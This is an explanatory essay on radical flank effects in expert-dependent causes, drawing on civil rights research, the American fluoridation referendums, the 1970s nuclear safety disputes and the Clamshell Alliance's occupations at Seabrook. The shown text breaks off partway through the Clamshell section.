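# Radical Flank Effects in Causes That Depend on Expert Authority

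## What a radical flank effect is and why technical causes might differ

A radical flank effect is the help or harm that a social movement's radicals bring to its moderates. The radicals, or radical flank, are the groups whose tactics or demands outsiders see as more extreme than the rest of the movement's. The moderates are the groups that use accepted means, such as reports, testimony, lawsuits and lobbying. The effect is positive when radicals make it easier for moderates to win support, money or concessions, and negative when they make it harder.

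Scholars first developed the idea by studying the American women's and civil rights movements, whose central claims were about justice. Other causes rest on claims about reactor accidents, genetically modified crops, the climate or, most recently, advanced AI. Few people can check these claims, so these causes need the public to trust experts. Radical tactics might do more damage to such causes, because they might lead the public to stop listening to the experts.

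Herbert Haines, the sociologist who coined the term "radical flank effect", describes it in his encyclopedia entry *Radical Flank Effects* as an interaction among radicals, moderates and third parties outside the movement. Whether a group counts as radical or moderate depends on how much legitimacy those outsiders grant its aims, language and tactics. A group can also be radical in one respect and moderate in another. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, distinguish tactics from political demands, and both from a group's beliefs, choice of words and openness to compromise. A physicist who testifies politely for closing every reactor in the country has a radical demand but moderate tactics, while people who glue themselves to a road for a small change in the speed limit use radical tactics for a moderate demand.

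The worry about expert causes is mainly about tactics. This fits the findings of Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), who varied radicals' tactics and demands separately in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. They found that the tactics consistently changed opinion of a moderate group, but the demands mostly did not.

### Origins in the women's and civil rights movements

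The political scientist Jo Freeman introduced the phrase "radical flank" in 1975, in *The Politics of Women's Liberation*. She used it for the more revolutionary women's groups, "against which other feminist organizations and individuals could appear respectable." Her description already includes the contrast effect, in which moderates look more reasonable when compared with radicals.

Haines found a way to measure the effect described in that remark. In a 1984 article and then in the book *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, Haines argued that militant Black groups had helped the civil rights mainstream, although many people believed they had hurt it by provoking a white backlash. The main evidence was that gifts to moderate organisations rose as Black radicalism grew. If radicals had been driving white sympathisers away, those gifts should have fallen.

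*An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), a review of Haines's book, summarises his argument. Haines arranged seven organisations from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), and traced their income from outside sources such as churches, unions, foundations and government between 1952 and 1970. The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957. After 1965 it generally fell for the two most radical groups, SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality. Haines also pointed out that Congress passed the civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965 during a racial crisis, and that these laws met long-standing demands of the moderate groups.

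Haines had to estimate or leave blank 46% of the income figures, though those for the moderates, which matter most to the argument, were more complete. Morgan also objects that much of the book's reasoning about radical pressure relies on the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims, yet its income data include neither group. Simpson and colleagues raise a deeper problem with this kind of historical evidence, which is that radicals may turn to extreme tactics because moderates are already winning the public's attention. Donations and radicalism would then rise together even if neither caused the other. Haines's figures make a general collapse of white support hard to believe, but they are weaker evidence that the radicals caused donations to rise.

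This history involves two mechanisms, which carry over to technical causes differently. Donors may think better of moderates by contrast with radicals, or officials may give moderates what they ask for to end a crisis, whatever anybody thinks of them. Neither mechanism depended much on expert authority, meaning people's readiness to accept a claim because qualified people make it, without checking it themselves. A donor in 1965 didn't need a specialist to explain what was wrong with segregation.

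### The credibility hypothesis

The credibility hypothesis is the claim that radical tactics hurt a cause more when the cause depends on expert authority. Credibility here means how competent and how trustworthy people judge a source to be. Spelled out, the hypothesis is a chain of four claims:

1. The public cannot check the technical case and relies on experts.
2. Radical tactics lower people's opinion of the radicals.
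3. That low opinion spills over to the experts who share the cause, or makes the experts withdraw from it.
4. The lost trust costs the cause more than the added attention brings.

The argument depends on every claim in the chain. If one were false, radicals could still harm a technical cause, but for some other reason.

*Out of the labs and into the streets*, an experiment on protesting environmental scientists, counts scientists among the most trusted groups in society. A cause that relies on them can therefore gain a good deal of trust, but it also has a good deal to lose. The rival view is that most people side with their party, their friends or their own sense of danger without seriously consulting experts, and then trust whichever experts agree. If so, trust in experts is a result of taking a side, and a technical cause should respond to radical tactics much as any other cause does.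 People also rely on experts more for some questions than for others. Most people cannot check a reactor's safety calculations, but a person whose street has flooded twice has some evidence about the weather.

Of the four claims, the one about opinion of the radicals is the best supported. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, ran six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. Participants gave less support to a movement when its protests were highly disruptive or seemed harmful to others. They judged such protests immoral, felt less connection to the protesters and identified with them less. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports the same reaction to disruptive climate activists in two further studies.

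In an October 2023 YouGov poll, Americans were more accepting of protest tactics when they liked the cause. The poll asked about the same eight tactics, from handing out flyers to rioting, once for the cause respondents supported most and once for the cause they opposed most. But in Feinberg and colleagues' experiments, the loss of support was largely independent of people's earlier views on the issue. This is evidence against the view that a blockade does a cause little harm because it mostly angers people whom the experts were never going to persuade.

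**Spillover to the experts.** The two sides predict opposite effects of radical action on the public's view of experts. Simpson and colleagues call the negative effect "guilt by association", in which the public sees one movement and thinks less of everyone in it. Under Freeman's contrast effect, an engineer who brings charts to a hearing the day after a blockade would instead seem more sober than before. Experiments have produced contrast, including one by Simpson and colleagues in which the moderate group taught the public about the scientific consensus on warming. However, their participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which favours contrast.

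Other results are more mixed. *Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025), a study in Germany, found that a street blockade lowered approval of the protesters' action but did not change feelings toward allied climate groups. A review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, found both positive and negative flank effects, with negative ones more likely when radicals use violence. Much may depend on who describes the relationship between experts and radicals. Opponents have good reason to present them as one group, while moderates can announce that they are separate. *They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment, found that this tactic improved public support for moderates.

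These studies mostly measured support for groups, which is quite different from believing an expert. A stranger's blockade probably wouldn't make a hydrologist seem worse at hydrology. If it had any effect, it would more likely make people doubt the hydrologist's motives, so a study that measured only perceived competence could miss the damage. Scientists who join protests themselves are a separate case. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* describes a large experiment that found no sign that joining protests reduced scientists' credibility more than merely endorsing them did.

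The other half of this claim is that experts withdraw, which can happen without any change in public opinion. Researchers who fear for their grants, or who dislike being associated with radicals, stop signing letters and giving testimony. The public may then trust experts as much as before but hear from fewer of them. The rival prediction is that disruption brings more experts into the debate, because journalists and officials who have to explain an event such as a blockade look for someone qualified to do it.

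Even if experts lose the public's trust, a cause may gain overall when many more people hear of it. In experiments by the political scientist Clara Vandeweerdt, reported in the University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025), participants who read a news article about a disruptive climate protest were 10 to 19 percent more likely than a control group to name climate change as a major issue. They were also less supportive of the activists' specific demand, as people who read about a road blockade against new Danish motorways became more likely to favour the motorways. Their wider concern about the climate did not change. In Britain, *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, by boiledfrogs, tested 100 real news articles on a roughly representative sample and also found that the environment rose among people's concerns. By contrast,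 Feinberg and colleagues found that support for the protesters' central cause fell in five of their six experiments.

These results measure attention to an issue, which a technical cause can gain without anyone hearing its technical case. The University of Hamburg reports that German media covered the road-blocking group Last Generation mainly in terms of extremism and criminality, while they usually covered the school-strike movement Fridays for Future alongside its demands. Readers of the first kind of story learn that protesters are upset about the climate and block roads, but little about the case for their demands. Disruption can also pressure officials directly, as it may have done in the 1960s, so a cause might win its concession while losing public trust.

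### An illustration in numbers

A small calculation shows how attention and trust trade off. The figures are invented.

Suppose 20% of the public hear a cause's technical case, and 60% of those who hear it trust the experts who make it. If people accept the case exactly when they have heard it and trust the experts, then 20% × 60% = 12% of the public accept it. Now suppose a blockade raises the share who hear the case to 30%.

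| Situation | Hear the case | Trust the experts | Accept the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the blockade | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| After, with a contrast effect | 30% | 65% | 19.5% |
| After, with trust unchanged | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| After, at the break-even point | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| After, with heavy spillover | 30% | 35% | 10.5% |

The cause gains if trust stays above 40% and loses if it drops below that. The break-even level is the old level of trust multiplied by the old audience and divided by the new one, here 60% × 20/30. A cause that wins a big new audience can therefore lose a lot of trust and still gain. If the blockade had raised the audience only to 23%, the break-even level would have been about 52%, and a fall of just under eight points would have cancelled the gain. Such a small fall matters because it applies to the whole audience, including the 20% who would have heard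 the case anyway.

A technical cause might fare worse than another because it depends more on trust in experts. Suppose a second cause has the same starting figures, but only half the people who hear its case decide by whether they trust the experts. The other half judge for themselves, and 60% of them agree regardless of that trust. If the same blockade raises the share who hear the case to 30% and cuts trust to 35%, the share who accept it is 30% × (½ × 35% + ½ × 60%), or about 14%. Acceptance of this cause therefore rises from 12% to 14%, while acceptance of the wholly technical cause fell from 12% to 10.5%. Trust would have to fall below 20% before the blockade reduced acceptance of the second cause.

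That result and the hypothesis both depend on the assumption that people who judge for themselves do not also turn against the cause because they dislike the radicals. If they do, both causes lose support, and the technical one may lose no more than the other.

### What a proper test would need

A test of the hypothesis has to compare the same tactic across causes that depend more and less on experts. Showing that a blockade hurts a technical cause is not enough, since blockades may hurt every cause about equally. An experimenter would need at least four groups of participants, each shown either a peaceful march or a blockade, for either a cause that rests on expert findings or one that people can judge unaided. The experimenter would then check whether the blockade, compared with the march, does more harm to the expert-dependent cause than to the other.

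Real causes also differ in other ways, especially popularity, so a cleaner design would use one cause and change only the argument for it. Some participants would read that a dam should come down because hydrologists have modelled its failure, and others that it should come down because it has flooded a valley anyone can visit. The experimenter would then measure belief in the claim and trust in experts who had taken no part in the protest, scoring their competence and trustworthiness separately. This survey would still miss experts who withdraw, and it could not measure how many people a protest reaches outside the study.

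No published experiment appears to make this comparison. The nearest is *An experimental study of support for protest causes and tactics*, from the Australian Institute of Criminology, which surveyed 13,301 Australians about environmental protests, protests against lockdowns and vaccination, and protests by "sovereign citizens", who believe that ordinary law does not bind them. The researchers randomly chose whether to ask each respondent about peaceful marching, blocked traffic or violent clashes with police. Whatever the cause, respondents were more likely to oppose disruptive and violent protests than peaceful ones, and they opposed the lockdown and vaccination protests most strongly.

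This is good evidence that disruption reduces support for protesters across very different causes. It is only loosely relevant to the credibility hypothesis, because the outcome was support for the protests, not trust in any expert. The causes also differ in ways other than how much they rely on technical claims. Environmental protesters mostly ask the public to believe scientists, while opponents of vaccination ask it to doubt doctors, so a loss of trust in experts would hurt the first cause and might well help the second.

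## Movements that invoke expert consensus and movements that oppose it

A consensus-invoking movement asks the public to believe what most of the relevant experts say, while a consensus-opposing movement asks the public to doubt it. People have to trust climate scientists a good deal before they will pay more for fuel on their advice. But a movement that only wants to stop a project doesn't have to persuade anyone of its own account. It may only need to make people unsure, and a few dissenting experts can do that, since a layperson who hears two doctors contradict each other can't easily tell which one the profession supports.

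### How fluoridation lost at the polls

The American fight over fluoridation, or adding fluoride to public water to prevent tooth decay, shows how much a movement can achieve by raising doubt. *Looking Back at Fluoridation*, by the sociologist Allan Mazur (2001), traces the fight to an experiment that the US Public Health Service began in a few cities in 1945, planning to compare cavity rates for ten years. Early results impressed some Wisconsin dentists, who pressed for faster action, and in 1950 the agency recommended fluoridation nationwide. The American Dental Association and the American Medical Association had endorsed it by 1951. Conservative citizens' groups protested almost at once that fluoride in higher doses was rat poison, and that medicating everyone through the tap was a step toward socialism.

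American towns held 1,139 referendums on fluoridation between 1950 and 1969 and rejected it in more than 60% of them, according to Mazur's *Disputes Between Experts* (1973). Yet polls before a campaign often showed large majorities in favour, the social scientist Brian Martin notes in *The sociology of the fluoridation controversy* (1989). The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky attributed the reversal to voters' confusion. They heard apparent experts on both sides, could not tell how much more authority the American Dental Association had than, say, the American Academy of Nutrition, and chose what looked like the safe option.

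A voter could reject fluoridation without being confused. Suppose a voter assigns a value of 1 to the better teeth if the dentists are right and a harm of 20 to the damage if the dissenters are right (both figures are invented). Voting yes then makes sense only if the chance that the dissenters are right is below 1 in 21, or about 5%. A voter who is 90% sure the dentists are right still sees a 10% chance that the dissenters are, and so votes no.

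The same arithmetic can favour a movement that invokes experts, if the experts are warning of a danger. A voter who gives scientists only a 10% chance of being right about a poisoned river may still want the factory upstream to stop. But the factory will keep running if people are too unsure to act. Caution and inaction both helped fluoridation's opponents, because both kept fluoride out of the water. Climate campaigners can also appeal to caution, but inaction works against them.

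The result also depended on who decided. Robert Crain, Elihu Katz and Donald Rosenthal studied more than 700 cities and found that those whose form of government gave citizens little say were more likely to adopt fluoridation. But doubt can also sway officials. In most of Europe, officials decided without referendums, and by the 1980s no large-scale fluoridation remained there. Martin quotes a Danish environment minister's explanation that questions about health and the environment "have not been and hardly can be clarified."

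### What the opposed experts said

In the 1973 article, Mazur compared the fluoridation dispute with one over radiation from nuclear power. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, researchers at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California, had claimed in 1969 that the radiation allowed by federal standards would cause at least 16,000 extra cases of cancer and leukaemia a year if the whole population received it. Mazur took passages on both disputes from articles, books, speeches and congressional hearings and set them side by side. Many of the passages about radiation would have fit the fluoridation dispute if "radiation" were changed to "fluoridation".

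Supporters of both technologies told the public to go by what most scientists thought, while opponents wanted each technology treated as harmful until its promoters proved it safe. Both sides said there was "no evidence" for the other's claims, which can mean either that researchers looked and found nothing or that nobody looked. Gofman used the phrase as a supporter of nuclear power and again, twelve years later, as a critic.

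Some of the disagreement came from answering different questions. Victor Bond of Brookhaven National Laboratory, one of Gofman's opponents, set out the two calculations like this:

| | Cancer cases per million people per millirem | Millirems per person a year | Millions of people | Cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gofman | 0.94 | 170 | 200 | about 32,000 |
| Bond | 0.1 | 0.001 | 200 | 0.02 |

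Gofman and Bond calculated different things, though anyone who saw only the last column would think that one of them was incompetent or lying. Gofman used the dose that the rules permitted, while Bond used an estimate of the dose that people actually received, and this difference accounts for a factor of 170,000. Gofman also counted all cancers, while Bond counted only leukaemia and thyroid cancer, the ones that most experts agreed radiation caused. This accounts for the remaining factor of about nine. The evidence on other cancers was thin. One study of atomic bomb survivors had found six breast cancers where about one and a half were expected.

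Experts could also describe the same data accurately yet read it in opposite ways. In 1938 H. Trendley Dean, whose work supported fluoridation, studied 236 children in six towns, which he divided into two groups. In the towns with less fluoride, 26% of the children had no cavities, compared with 49% in the towns with more. The physician F. B. Exner, an opponent, listed the towns one by one. In East Moline, with 1.5 parts per million of fluoride, only 11% of the children had no cavities, while in Pueblo, with 0.6, 37% had none.

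Mazur thought that calm analysis could resolve cases where experts were talking past each other, but that some honest disagreement would remain. He did not survey any lay audience, so his remarks about public confusion are inferences from what the experts wrote. They are reasonable, because if critics with strong and weak cases argue in the same way, a listener can't tell them apart by their style of argument and has to rely on counting experts or on caution.

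### Whether news coverage raises opposition by itself

In the early 1980s Mazur went further and proposed that opposition to a technology rises with the amount of news coverage, regardless of its content. He suggested that "media attention tends to elicit a conservative public bias," meaning a bias toward caution. If so, even a balanced article about fluoridation could produce opponents, because readers remember that there is a dispute. Radicals who oppose a technology would then help their cause whenever they made the news, even if every journalist condemned them.

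In *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media*, Gutteling (2005) objected that the evidence was indirect. Mazur had compared the amount of coverage with measures such as the size of demonstrations or the number of threatening letters in a given year. Demonstrations make news, so the two would rise together even if the coverage persuaded nobody. Mazur's later account of fluoridation suggests another explanation. Activism, coverage and opposition in the polls all rose when the country was worried about something larger, such as communism in the early 1950s or trace poisons around 1970, and that worry could have caused all three.

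Gutteling tested Mazur's hypothesis that any coverage helps opponents, using material from an international project on biotechnology that compared media content and public reactions in the same study. The data did not support it. The result covers only one technology, but it is more direct evidence than any Mazur had. Clara Vandeweerdt's finding that Danes who read about a road blockade became more favourable to the motorways also counts against the hypothesis.

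Mazur has kept the idea and gives it a chapter in a later book, *Technical Controversies over Public Policy*. Some evidence on fracking, the extraction of gas by fracturing rock, seems to support it. *No Fracking Way*, a study of the documentary *Gasland*, found that the film increased online searches and news coverage, and that local screenings contributed to protests that helped bring about local moratoriums. But *Gasland* was an argument against fracking, so its effect may have come from what people heard about fracking rather than how often they heard it.

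### Martin's objection

Most social scientists who studied fluoridation assumed that it was safe and effective, and attributed votes against it to problems with the voters, such as poor education, alienation and confusion. Martin and Richards (1995), in *Scientific Knowledge, Controversy, and Public Decision-Making*, call this approach a "sociology of error" because researchers who use it look for social causes only on the side they think is mistaken.

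Martin's best example is a survey of people who had signed a petition against fluoridation in Massachusetts. The researchers asked them to agree or disagree with twelve statements and concluded that opponents were misinformed. One statement was that nobody had thoroughly tested the long-term effects of fluoride. The researchers counted agreement as a wrong answer, although some reputable scientists agreed with the statement. Supporters were bound to look better informed on a test scored this way. Martin also argues that two people can accept the same evidence and still disagree, because one thinks a small risk is worth taking for children's teeth and the other would rather let families buy fluoride tablets.

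The objection applies less to Mazur than to most of the field, and Martin names him among the few who took the dissenting scientists seriously. The objection also does not make all dissent equally good. John Yiamouyiannis, a prominent opponent, reported that cities with fluoridated water had more deaths from cancer, but he had not adjusted properly for their older populations. The National Research Council reviewed more than 50 studies in 1993 and found no credible evidence of a link between fluoridation and cancer. Martin and Richards admit that treating two sides alike gives the unorthodox one more credibility than it would otherwise have.

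Still, Martin is right that people can vote against experts' advice without distrusting the experts. Someone who objects to compulsory medication would vote no however much they trusted dentists about teeth. The credibility hypothesis doesn't apply to such a person, and a study that counts every no vote as distrust will exaggerate how much trust matters.

### What the asymmetry predicts for radical tactics

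A movement that invokes expert consensus depends most on public trust in the experts, and it risks that trust when it uses radical tactics. If a blockade makes people suspect the motives of the scientists whom the blockaders quote, the movement has no other body of experts to turn to. The harm should be greatest when the movement asks people to accept something new on the experts' word, and smaller when it warns of a danger, since people may act on a warning they only half believe.

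Radicals in a movement that opposes expert consensus have less expert support to lose, because most experts are on the other side. They can help their movement by publicizing the dispute and by drawing the majority's experts into a fight. Dentists and doctors who promoted fluoridation wanted to rely on their standing and avoid debate, but they had to run a political campaign, which threatened their image as neutral experts. Mazur reports that fluoridation was more likely to lose when the campaign was more acrimonious, and suspects that attacks on the opponents' reputations contributed to the defeats. This pattern fits the prediction, but strong opposition could have caused both the acrimony and the defeats.

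A movement that opposes expert consensus has few experts, and its radicals can make those few look like cranks. Some opponents of fluoridation blamed it for nymphomania and susceptibility to communism. Respectable scientists and physicians also opposed it, but few neutral commentators took their arguments seriously, while critics of radiation got a respectful hearing for very similar ones. One explanation Mazur offers is that academics loathed Senator Joseph McCarthy's anti-communist campaign and associated the antifluoridation movement with it. He also allows that the radiation critics may have had a better case or more eminent scientists, and that worry about trace poisons became common only around 1970. The comparison therefore can't show how much their association with the movement hurt the dissenting scientists. The fluoridation case does show that a movement can keep winning referendums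 despite a terrible reputation among intellectuals. But the movement was extreme mostly in its claims, so the case is weak evidence about the effects of blockades or sabotage.

If this is right, radical tactics should hurt an opposing movement most before regulators and scientific panels, where its experts need a hearing, and least in a public vote. A bitter dispute might also lower trust in experts generally, whichever side behaved badly. That would favour opposing movements everywhere, because radicals on either side would hurt the movement that invokes expert consensus.

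Climate groups and the scientists who protest with them invoke an expert consensus, while vaccine opponents and the activists who destroyed trials of genetically modified crops oppose one. Three other cases don't fit this division neatly. The Union of Concerned Scientists used its own experts to challenge the nuclear industry, AIDS activists learned enough science to argue with researchers, and experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. The dam licensing case is useful mainly because expert regulators, not voters, make the decision.

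### Cases that the division does not fit

Sometimes the experts are divided. Around 1970 they disagreed about whether low doses of radiation did any harm. Some thought that radiation below a threshold caused practically no cancer, while Gofman and Tamplin thought that the risk was proportional to the dose, however small. A study of radium workers found no cancer among the 183 people in the groups with the lowest exposures, which looked like evidence of a threshold. Gofman and Tamplin replied that their model predicted only 0.28 cases in the largest of those groups, which had 80 people, so finding none was no surprise. Many of their opponents also assumed proportionality when setting safety standards, because it was more cautious. Gofman and Tamplin therefore disagreed with most experts about how many people would die, but not about whether it was prudent to assume that any dose could harm.

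When experts are divided, people can also more easily take a side first and pick their experts afterwards. Seale and Fulkerson find this in the debate about fracking, where claims about the science typically follow from ideology and each side accuses the other of ignoring science.

Experts may also agree on the facts but not on the policy. Mazur proposed that a panel of scientific judges should rule on how many cancers a given dose of radiation would cause, but not on how many a society should accept. A dentist can be certain that fluoride prevents decay without thinking that it should be added to drinking water. Several countries in Europe and Latin America add it to table salt instead, which people can choose not to buy. When a movement claims expert backing for its policy but has it only for its facts, opponents can easily reply that the experts have not endorsed the policy. Radicals make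 this reply easier because their demands tend to go further beyond what the experts have agreed on.

Finally, a consensus can change. Early studies credited fluoridation with reducing cavities by 50% to 70%, but studies in the 1980s found reductions of only 8% to 37% among adolescents, probably because people everywhere were by then getting fluoride from toothpaste, food and drinks. Politics has moved further than professional opinion. Utah's governor signed a ban on fluoridation in 2025 (Campbell, 2025, *With Fluoride Ban, Utah Sets Out To Be The California*), and the US Environmental Protection Agency has begun an expedited review of fluoride's health risks (Water Online, *EPA Hits Key Milestone In Expedited Review Of Fluoride*). The American Dental Association's *Fluoridation FAQs* still defend the practice, and Terrell (2026), writing in a magazine hostile to it, complains in *Bills to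 Remove Fluoride From Water Getting Watered Down* that dental and public health groups have weakened or killed bills to restrict it. If most dentists did change their minds, anti-fluoridation activists could make the same claims as before but would now be invoking a consensus, and would have more reason to worry about their radicals.

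## The Union of Concerned Scientists and the Clamshell Alliance

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) and the Clamshell Alliance both campaigned against nuclear power from New England in the 1970s, and both relied on claims about how reactors could fail. UCS wrote technical reports and questioned government witnesses at hearings. Clamshell's members sat down on the construction site of a nuclear plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, until police carried them away. These tactics make UCS the moderate group and Clamshell the radical flank, although UCS at one point wanted the output of some working reactors cut by as much as half.

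### A group of two

In December 1968, fifty senior professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) signed a statement against the misuse of science that was partly about the Vietnam War. Professors and students formed UCS early the next year, and the group still publishes the statement as its founding document, the *1968 MIT Faculty Statement*.

Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, described the early years of the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) in an interview with Finn Aaserud, *Henry Kendall* (1986). Hundreds of people had signed up in 1969, but by early 1972 only Kendall and Daniel Ford were keeping UCS going. Ford had been studying the costs of pollution at Harvard when he found worrying information about reactor safety. He had joined a challenge to the licence of the Pilgrim plant in Plymouth, Massachusetts, but he was not a physicist, so he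 went to UCS for help in the spring of 1971.

The group already had a routine of finishing a technical study, presenting it at a press conference and then testifying about it. Kendall thought its early work on other subjects had attracted little notice because many people were saying the same things. He believed UCS knew things about reactor safety that no other critic knew.

### What the core cooling dispute was about

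The fuel in a reactor goes on producing heat after the operators stop the chain reaction, so water has to keep flowing over it. If a large pipe breaks and the water rushes out, an emergency core cooling system is meant to replace it before the fuel melts.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had long counted on the containment building around the reactor to hold in radioactivity even if the fuel melted. Walker (1992) explains in *Containing the Atom*, a history of nuclear regulation, that by 1966 the agency was no longer sure the building would hold. Public safety then depended heavily on emergency cooling, and engineers had little experimental evidence that it would work.

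In late 1970 researchers in Idaho ran four tests on a small model reactor with a core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power plant. They heated the core electrically, let the water escape through a break and turned on the emergency cooling. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break.

At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, other researchers tested the metal tubes that hold the fuel. Manufacturers said the tubes would survive below 2,700°F. The Oak Ridge tubes became brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or thirty-five minutes at 1,950°F. Brittle tubes can shatter, and if the core collapses into a heap, water can't circulate through it.

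Neither result proved that the cooling in a real plant would fail. The Idaho model had only one loop of pipe, for example, while power plants have two to four, which give the water other ways to reach the core. The dispute was about what the AEC should do while nobody knew whether the cooling would work.

The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet until the *Washington Post* reported them in May 1971. In June it issued interim rules. The tubes had to stay below 2,300°F in an accident, and designers had to assume that the emergency water would miss the core during the first phase, which meant losing a quarter to a third of the water. The AEC's regulatory staff considered the rules cautious enough to go on licensing plants.

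UCS disagreed in two reports. In July 1971 it concluded that emergency cooling was "likely to fail" in such an accident and called for a halt to new operating licences. In October it attacked the rules in detail, arguing that 2,300°F was too hot, that the computer programs for predicting the cooling were inadequate, and that the rules were based on the assumption that the core would keep its shape.

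Walker finds no new information in the July report and says it succeeded because it was clear enough for journalists to understand. This is hard to reconcile with Kendall's belief that UCS knew things nobody else did, though Kendall was talking about several years of work rather than one report.

Some of the government's own specialists privately expressed similar doubts in milder language. William Cottrell, who directed the nuclear safety programme at Oak Ridge, told the AEC that his staff weren't sure the 2,300°F limit would always keep the tubes from becoming brittle. Members of the AEC's task force distrusted the computer programs. On this narrow question, UCS was much closer to expert opinion than an outsider could have known. In December 1971, a licensing board decided that it didn't know enough about emergency cooling to license the Indian Point II plant in New York.

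The AEC opened a public hearing on the rules in January 1972. AEC staff, the four American reactor manufacturers and eighteen utilities faced a coalition of sixty citizens' groups, with UCS as its technical arm. The sessions ended in July 1973 and produced a 20,000-page transcript, according to Ford and Kendall's *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1974). They considered it the first hearing at which the public could investigate how the AEC made its safety policy. The AEC announced new requirements in December 1973.

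Kendall became convinced that officials had understood the problems all along, hidden them, and pressed government researchers to keep quiet. Kendall was not a neutral witness, but Walker, who wrote his history as an employee of the agency that replaced the AEC, also found that the AEC had tried to keep the test results from the public and, for a time, from the congressional committee that oversaw it.

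### Winning publicity and guarding accuracy

During the hearings, Kendall and Ford decided that they needed a much bigger audience, and they turned to Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate known for his car safety campaign. Kendall recalled that it took six months to persuade Nader, who first wanted to be sure the technical case was sound. But *Three Mile Island* (2019), a history of the 1979 accident and the debate that preceded it, dates the approach to November 1972 and a speech in which Nader denounced nuclear power to the 21st of that month. Kendall and Ford may have been briefing Nader's staff since the spring, or Kendall may have misremembered after fourteen years.

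In January 1973, Nader and UCS jointly asked for a halt to work on plants in the early stages of construction, along with the cuts in output. By November 1974, at the Critical Mass '74 conference, Nader wanted every existing plant shut as fast as possible. Kendall told the same conference that he preferred tight restrictions and a gradual phase-out, and the audience groaned. UCS thus had a more radical ally well before Clamshell existed, and was willing to disagree with him in front of his supporters.

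UCS mostly worked alone. Kendall told Aaserud that this was because few other groups had the technical skill and joint projects tended to become muddled. He also thought that many environmental groups held badly supported views and would not drop them. Exceptions included the coalition at the hearings and a joint report with the Sierra Club, a large environmental organisation. The report argued that an AEC study had seriously underestimated the hazards of reactor accidents (Gruss, 1974, *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*).

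Kendall was cautious because he believed that a single serious technical error could ruin a group of critics. Their opponents would search every document for one and keep reminding people of it. He also thought it was dangerous to claim more than the evidence supported, since other scientists would notice and withdraw their support. He thought the government could get away with such errors but its critics could not. By his own count, UCS had made only one or two mistakes in its history, none of which did it much harm in the nuclear debate.

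This is close to the credibility hypothesis, except that Kendall worried about bad arguments rather than bad behaviour. By his reasoning, an ally who exaggerated was a risk even if he never broke a law.

UCS did lose experts. Ian Forbes, who had helped write its criticism of the AEC in 1971, decided by 1974 that the cooling problem was solved. He became a vocal supporter of nuclear power and accused UCS and its most famous ally, Nader, of polarising the issue and making reasoned debate almost impossible. Kendall remembered a graduate student in nuclear engineering who left after learning that a critic would have no future in the field. Civil disobedience played no part in either departure.

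UCS also could not win by showing that more scientists agreed with it. In 1975 it sent about 16,000 people a petition for a drastic reduction in reactor building, and about 2,300 signed. The American Nuclear Society, an organisation of nuclear professionals, answered with more than 32,000 signatures for a statement in favour of nuclear power and coal. Petitions don't measure opinion as polls do, but anyone who went by the totals would have sided with the industry. UCS needed people to examine its evidence, or at least to believe that UCS had examined it carefully.

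### Clamshell's occupations

Clamshell's founders had given up on hearings. In June 1976 a federal licensing board approved construction of two reactors at Seabrook, although the town had voted against the plant in March by 768 to 632. *Seabrook, Nuclear Power, and the Clamshell Alliance* (Science for the People, 1976) reports that about fifty people, nearly all from New Hampshire, formed the alliance in July. An older group was still fighting the plant in court, but Clamshell's members thought the regulatory process had become a farce, in the words of *Stop Seabrook Oct 6* (The Harvard Crimson, 1979).

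Their model was Wyhl in West Germany, where 28,000 people had forced their way onto the site of a planned nuclear plant in 1975. Protesters held the site for more than a year, and the plant was never built.

The fullest account of what followed is Downey's *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity* (1986). Gary Downey attended Clamshell's meetings in 1978 and 1979, interviewed former members in 1982, and rescued copies of the alliance's files from a damp barn in Massachusetts. The main actions at Seabrook were these:

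| Date | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 1976 | First occupation | 18 arrests |
| Late August 1976 | Second occupation | 180 arrests |
| 30 April 1977 | Third occupation | 1,414 arrests |
| June 1978 | Legal rally | Over 20,000 people attended |
| October 1979 | Occupation attempt by a breakaway group | 400 police kept out 3,000 people |
| May 1980 | Second attempt by the same group | 900 police kept out 1,800 people |

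The 1977 occupation made Clamshell famous. The protesters refused bail, and the state held them in National Guard armouries for two weeks before the governor gave in and released them on favourable terms. They had made all their decisions together in the armouries, and it had worked. About three dozen similar alliances formed around the country within a year.

Clamshell decided everything by consensus, so one person could block a proposal. Local groups, regions and the whole alliance all had to agree, and a decision could take two months or more. In the spring of 1978, more than 5,000 people had trained for a fourth occupation when the state offered the site for a legal three-day rally. Some residents had received threats for letting occupiers camp on their land, and the offer was popular locally, according to NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance*, written by a former Clamshell staff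 member.

There was no time to reach consensus, so Clamshell's coordinating committee accepted the offer on its own. The rally was Clamshell's biggest event, and it drew local people who would have stayed away from anything illegal. It also split the alliance, because construction continued and the committee had broken the rule that mattered most to many members. Schneider's *Beyond Seabrook* (1978) asked whether the offer had been a victory or a way of taming the movement.

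At a congress in January 1979, members considered 55 proposals and passed none. In March, more than 150 of them met for a weekend and agreed by consensus that a 90% majority could break a deadlock. They had still not decided what to do at Seabrook, and in June some members proposed an occupation in which people would wear helmets and gas masks and cut through the fences. Others replied that cutting a fence was violent and that the masks would provoke the police.

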